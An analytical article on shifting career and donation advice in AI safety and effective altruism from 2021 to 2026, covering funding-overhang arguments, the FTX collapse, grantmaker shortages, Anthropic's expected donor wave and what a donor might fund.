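By 2026, career advisers said more clearly who each piece of advice was for. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd suggested comparing jobs on their impact, the skills and contacts they provide, personal fit, other personal goals, and what they would teach someone about their own career. He thought the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon made immediate impact more important, but that people should still invest in themselves.

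His example was a year of retraining that makes someone 20% more productive, which he said would make up for the lost year in roughly four or five years. Strictly, it takes five years of work after the training. Someone who expects only five useful years in total, including the training, needs a gain of 25% to break even (4 × 1.25 = 5). Todd believed many people could do better than 20%, for instance by studying machine learning or moving into policy.

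The calculation assumes that the person could already do useful work and will find a job afterwards. Someone who can't get hired today gives up less by retraining, but they may gain nothing from the year if the employers they approach are short of supervisors. Todd also recommended learning to manage teams of AI agents, which is safer in this respect because people can use the skill on almost any problem.

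Todd recommended considering both joining an organisation and starting one. He said that a really good new organisation could raise money quickly and that important gaps remained, but he thought founding one was probably wrong for most people. He also thought entrepreneurial people undervalued joining. Making an effective organisation 5% better can do more good than creating a new one, even if it feels less satisfying.

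Advice on applications has also become more specific. *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* warns newcomers to AI safety that they may have the skills for a job but lack context. Its author guesses that 30–50% of paid roles in the movement are filled without a traditional open round. If that is even roughly right, someone who only answers advertisements misses a large share of the jobs, and getting to know people in the field may help more than sending another ten applications.

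*Applying to EA orgs?*, by a recruiter at the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, recommends choosing volunteering, internships and part-time jobs with a future application in mind. The recruiter notes that many people who founded a non-profit through the incubator's programme had been rejected in an earlier round. This is a good reason not to treat one rejection as final, but it doesn't show how many people reapplied and never got in.

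80,000 Hours now lists founding an organisation and earning to give among its top career paths, alongside several kinds of AI work. On its earning to give page, it recommends this path to people better suited to a high-earning job than to direct work, and says some readers should shortlist it. One participant in the 2026 thread, who had worked at several effective altruist organisations, thought that most people in the movement should earn to give because there were too few jobs.

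Yet 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the field's new money might take years to spend because there are too few people to decide where it should go. It encourages readers who understand the subject and are good at evaluating projects to become grantmakers. After reading both pages, a well-paid software engineer without that knowledge could reasonably decide to donate, but would then have to find an organisation that could use the money soon.

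## Why did donors get contradictory advice?

Between 2021 and 2026, prospective donors to AI safety heard first that the field had more money than it could use, and later that money was its main limit. They then heard that they should give before a large amount of new money arrived, and that there were too few people to spend it well. The amount of money available did change a great deal in those years. But advisers often said that people were scarce without explaining how a donation could help, so donors could easily conclude that giving money wouldn't ease the shortage.

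### Does a lack of people make money less useful?

The organisation in the earlier example has money for ten posts but has filled only two. Another donation would pay for an eleventh post, which would also stay empty, so a field that lacks people seems to have little use for money.

This argument holds only if the donation has to pay for more of the same posts on the same terms. Suppose the eight empty posts pay $100,000 each and a donor has $200,000. If the donor funds two more posts, there will be ten vacancies instead of eight. If the donor pays for a $25,000 course for each of eight rejected applicants, teaching them the skill they lacked, the organisation can fill all eight posts and use $800,000 a year in salary money that was going unspent. The shortage of people makes this donation achieve more, because someone else has already funded the salaries.

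Donors therefore need to know whether money can buy what is missing, and how soon. Advertising can reach more applicants within weeks, and a course can teach some skills within months. A funder can hire people to assess applications, though they will need to know the subject. A new organisation can employ people existing employers have no room for, provided it has someone to manage them. But research judgement takes years to develop. If the field lacks it and few outsiders have it, the pessimistic conclusion is roughly right for the next few years. That conclusion is also right about a gift to an organisation that has plenty of money but can't hire.

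Even then, the money isn't lost. *What I mean by “funding overhang”*, a forum post from July 2022, describes a stream of people offering to do projects and a stream of donors offering to pay for them. When there is far more money than good projects, most extra money goes into reserve and becomes valuable once the balance changes. A small donor who pays for a project that a large funder would have supported has much the same effect, because the large funder keeps its money for later. One commenter added that such a surplus exists only relative to the standard employers set, so recruiting more people who fall below that standard doesn't reduce it.

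### 2021: more money than people

A 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post about work on global catastrophic risks in general made the fullest case that money can't easily be turned into talent. It argued that many top researchers in that area could probably earn at least $1 million a year in finance. At that salary, $10 billion buys 10,000 years of work, or 250 careers of 40 years. Employers also struggle to tell who is good, and some of the best people care little about money. The post suggested that probably no reasonable salary would persuade the mathematician Terence Tao to join a hedge fund. It also raised Todd's concern about paying researchers who did not share the funder's motives.

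The figure of 250 careers is too low. At $100,000 a year, the cost 80,000 Hours used in its own illustration, the same money would pay for 2,500. The post accepted that many altruistic people will take a larger pay cut than they would ever donate, and it advised readers planning to earn to give to consider direct work instead. But it also recommended building up management and training so that organisations could use more people, and a donor can pay for at least some of that.

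A leader of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, offered it as a counterexample. It had used donations to hire researchers, including one several other organisations had turned down, and would hire more if it could afford to. A sceptic replied that it was too early to call this a success, and that Rethink Priorities was drawing on people others had already brought into the community. The leader saw nothing wrong with that, because there were far more promising junior researchers than posts with proper supervision.

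Writing for 80,000 Hours in July 2021, Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism as a whole and were giving away about 1% of it a year. Committed funds had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, and in recent years they had grown much faster than the number of people involved. He also updated his illustration of the overhang, assuming $50 billion and 7,500 people. Employing 30% of those people would cost $225 million a year, while the money could yield $1 billion a year indefinitely. That would leave $775 million a year unspent, about six times as much as in his example for 2015.

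Todd said he would typically value one more suitable research lead, founder or grantmaker as highly as a new donor giving more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. For supporting roles, his range was $400,000 to $4 million. He concluded that earning to give had become less valuable compared with direct work, though medium-sized donors could still find good projects that the largest funders missed.

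More than a third of the $46 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and most of that was the estimated value of their company. Readers who remembered only the total would have missed Todd's warnings that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value and that its founders had so far given only millions a year.

### 2022: the bar and the crash

By July 2022, technology shares and cryptocurrencies had fallen sharply, and Todd wanted people to drop a phrase he had helped to spread. In *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, he proposed talking instead about the bar, meaning how much good a project must do per dollar to deserve funding. The bar falls when more money is available and rises when there is less, but extra money never stops being useful. For work on the long-term future, he guessed that the bar had fallen from 10 units in 2015 to 2, and then risen to 3. On those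 figures, an extra dollar still did a fifth as much good when the bar was lowest as it had in 2015.

One reader complained that 80,000 Hours had a pattern of spreading a simple idea to a wide audience and later telling people they had taken it too far. Todd partly agreed. He said he found it hard to predict how readers would misunderstand his posts, and asked whether he should write half as many and check them more carefully. He didn't think this phrase had led anyone into the wrong career.

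FTX collapsed that November. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) described the anger and the scramble for answers that followed. According to a later account by someone in AI safety, FTX had given money freely, which encouraged many new people and projects to enter the field. After the collapse, some promised grants never arrived, and some organisations held back money they had already received in case they had to return it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, raised its bar so far that 28% of its earlier 2022 grants would have failed to meet it. Many of the people FTX's money had attracted were still looking for funding.

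### 2023: too little money or too few grantmakers?

For years, grantmakers in AI alignment had told the researcher John Wentworth that they had money left over after funding everyone who looked promising. In July 2023, he reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that this had reversed within a month or two. His evidence was mostly word of mouth. He had heard that one grant round had received far more promising applications than it could fund, and that the Long-Term Future Fund could not afford all the grants it wanted to make.

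Wentworth told donors who had held back that now was the time to give. He also thought grants for recruiting and training newcomers had become much less attractive. That follows if good projects are already waiting for money, since newcomers would only add to the number waiting. Two years earlier, donors had been hearing nearly the opposite.

Commenters disagreed about what limited grants from Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. One had heard from its staff that the problem was a lack of qualified grantmakers. Another pointed out that it had publicly raised its bar for grants because there was less money overall. Ajeya Cotra, who handled its grants for technical AI safety, explained in 2023 that it wanted to spend more on the field, but she was the only person there working mainly on technical research projects. She had put off inviting applications because she could not have kept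 up with them.

One commenter's count of 2022 grants shows why both complaints could be accurate. Open Philanthropy spent about $70 million on 53 AI safety grants, an average of $1.3 million. The Long-Term Future Fund spent about $5 million on 135 grants, an average of $38,000. An extra $1 million would have let the smaller fund make about 26 more grants of average size, if it had time to assess them. The same sum would have made almost no difference to Open Philanthropy, which needed more of Cotra's time.

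The smaller funds needed little compared with what Open Philanthropy was spending. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety*, from October 2023, reported that the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund for community projects expected monthly shortfalls of $450,000 and $550,000, respectively, over the next six months. The combined $6 million was less than 1% of the $700 million that Open Philanthropy planned to give to all causes that year.

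News of the funding shortage spread slowly. *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, published in August 2023, was written by someone who had spent about six months trying to choose between earning to give and alignment research. No one they asked had said that money was a major limit. The writer suggested that organisations say publicly when they were short of money, even if they had no time to collect figures. This would take almost no effort, and it would have helped more than another estimate of the whole community's wealth.

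### 2025: gaps left by the largest donor

By January 2025, Todd, who had announced the surplus, was telling donors where to give. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2025), he argued that money had not kept pace with the field's growth since the release of ChatGPT. He had recently helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which planned to give $5–15 million but gave more than $19 million and still did not fill all the gaps.

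The main reason was that more than half of the philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, which had stopped funding several areas, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, and groups connected with the rationality community, such as LessWrong. As a foundation, it could not pay for political campaigns. Many think tanks outside the United States also did not want to seem influenced by an American funder. Todd guessed that organisations in these categories had access to only about a quarter of the available money and faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did.

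This kind of gap can exist no matter how much money the field has. Todd also suggested smaller donors could act as "angel donors", backing new organisations that need less than $250,000 and passing the successful ones on to Open Philanthropy. He listed MATS and two newer fellowships among the programmes that could use more money, though he expected each extra fellow to add less.

A few weeks later, the Long-Term Future Fund's *Quick nudge to apply to the LTFF grant round* (2025) sounded different. It told applicants that there were "funders willing to pay for projects" and that there had probably never been a better time to work on AI safety. Both messages can be true, because a fund can have money for small projects while organisations that the main donor has ruled out lack funding. But neither message was a good guide to the field as a whole.

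### December 2025: give before Anthropic's staff do

Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, normally gives away half his income. In December 2025, he was considering using some of his savings to give more. Many employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, were sympathetic to effective altruism, and he expected some of them to become very rich when the company went public. Money given before then would probably go further.

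Kaufman's example was a charity that expects $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A supporter with $200,000 could give it all now or half in each year. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's budget but only 1% to next year's. If each doubling of a budget does the same amount of good, that money does about nine times as much good if given this year. Kaufman also knew from experience that programmes take time to grow, so he particularly wanted to help organisations get ready to use larger sums later.

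The argument depends on a large, sudden increase in funding. One commenter objected that funders such as Coefficient Giving should have anticipated the money and spent more of their own earlier, which would have narrowed the difference between the years. Kaufman himself warned that the company could fail, that the listing could be years away, or that the staff might support other causes. When he wrote, a prediction market's median estimate for the listing was June 2027.

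### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, assuming that each founder held about 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion. At the listing price, the same percentage stakes would make the pledges worth about $150 billion. The true figure is probably lower because Anthropic has issued new shares since March, and it will change with the share price until the founders sell or donate their shares.

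Wealth on paper also takes time to become donations. Before Anthropic's listing, staff could generally sell shares only when the company arranged it. In February 2026, for example, Transformer reported an offer to buy up to $6 billion of shares from current and former employees. After a listing, insiders commonly have to wait up to six months to sell, and a charity that receives restricted shares usually has to wait as well. For Anthropic, a six-month wait would end in May 2027. Donors can then put money into a donor-advised fund, which gives them an immediate tax deduction but sets no deadline for passing the money on to charities. American donor-advised funds held more than $326 billion in the 2024 financial year, and more than a third of them make no grants in a given year.

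Nobody can yet say how much will go to AI safety. Some donors may prefer global health or political campaigns, and those who took a voluntary giving pledge can break it. Even money meant for AI safety may not reach every part of the field. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. According to Transformer, groups campaigning to pause AI development were also unlikely to receive much. A large increase in funding could therefore leave some organisations as short of money as they were in Todd's account.

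### Who would spend the money?

Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker, estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated and recommended AI safety grants full time. He said he had low confidence in this figure, which had taken him about 20 minutes, and thought that including leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs would raise it to 70–90. He expected the field's funders to give away more than $1 billion in 2026. That would be roughly $17–33 million for each full-time grantmaker.

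Hazell said Coefficient Giving had regularly rejected or delayed proposals that might well have deserved money, mostly because nobody had time to assess them properly. Staff also had ideas for new projects that they never explored. He argued that hiring more grantmakers would also bring in more money, since donors give more readily when someone can find good uses for it.

Hazell's best figures come from Coefficient Giving's technical team. The team roughly tripled within a year, to three grant investigators, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team thought that the good done per dollar had stayed about the same. If so, many good projects had been waiting for grantmakers' attention. But this is a funder's judgement of its own recent grants, and some of those projects will take years to show results. Hazell was also trying to persuade readers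 to become grantmakers, and said that many of his best examples were too sensitive to publish.

The obvious response, hiring more grantmakers, is slow because they need to know the field and experienced colleagues have to train them. In 2019, Alfrink had made a similar complaint about vetting, and the problem remained after seven years of growing budgets.

Other people want funding methods that need fewer grantmakers. A prize lets a funder pay for a result without deciding in advance who is likely to achieve it. The $10 million Ansari XPRIZE for private spaceflight attracted 26 teams, which together spent more than $100 million. Funders can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, and manufacturers eventually supplied three qualifying vaccines. One proposal for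 AI safety includes a prize of at least $100 million and regular bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for tasks such as reproducing a paper's main result.

These methods suit work that a judge can check. Anyone can see whether a spacecraft has reached space, but researchers disagree about whether a given result makes advanced AI safer. A funder that chooses the wrong test will pay for the wrong work, and choosing a good test takes the same expertise as grantmaking. Prizes also move the risk to the competitors. In the XPRIZE, the teams together spent more than ten times the prize money. A company with investors may accept that risk, but a newly trained researcher with rent to pay can't. Funders would also still need grantmakers for other work, such as finding a founder for a missing organisation or helping an applicant improve a weak plan.

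A compromise is to give many specialists small sums to distribute part time. This uses knowledge that full-time grantmakers may lack, but it takes some of the specialists away from research.

### What should a donor fund if the field "lacks talent"?

Donors who hear that AI safety lacks talent could reasonably fund outreach, a fellowship, salaries for experienced staff, or a grantmaking team, depending on what they assume is causing the shortage.

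| Reading | What to fund | When it adds little |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant shortage | Outreach to people who have not heard of the jobs | Employers already have many suitable applicants |
| Skill mismatch | A fellowship or course that teaches a named skill | Graduates still need supervision that nobody can give |
| Senior shortage | Higher salaries for experienced staff | Pay isn't what keeps suitable people away |
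| Too little vetting capacity | Grantmaking teams, shared assessments or prizes | Few of the projects or applicants are good |
| Too little training capacity | Managers, and time for senior staff to teach | Suitable people don't want to manage |

Donors' choices can work against each other. When employers lack time to vet applicants, for example, a donor who funds outreach adds to the backlog of applications that another donor is paying to reduce.

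Grantmaking teams look like good value when money is waiting to be granted. Suppose a grantmaker costs $200,000 a year, directs $20 million, and makes those grants do 5% more good than they otherwise would. That improvement is worth $1 million, five times the grantmaker's cost. But if the funder already has time to read every proposal carefully and rejects most of them as weak, a second grantmaker who only reads proposals may improve nothing, and the donor would do better to support people who can start projects.

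The expected wave of donations also affects what to fund first. A donor who expects it has a reason to start with whatever takes longest to develop, such as experienced managers and grantmakers, because money that arrives in 2027 can't make up for starting their training late. A donor who doubts it, or who cares about work that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to support, may do more good by covering an existing organisation's salaries. Either donor can ask the organisation what it failed to do last year and whether money would have changed that.
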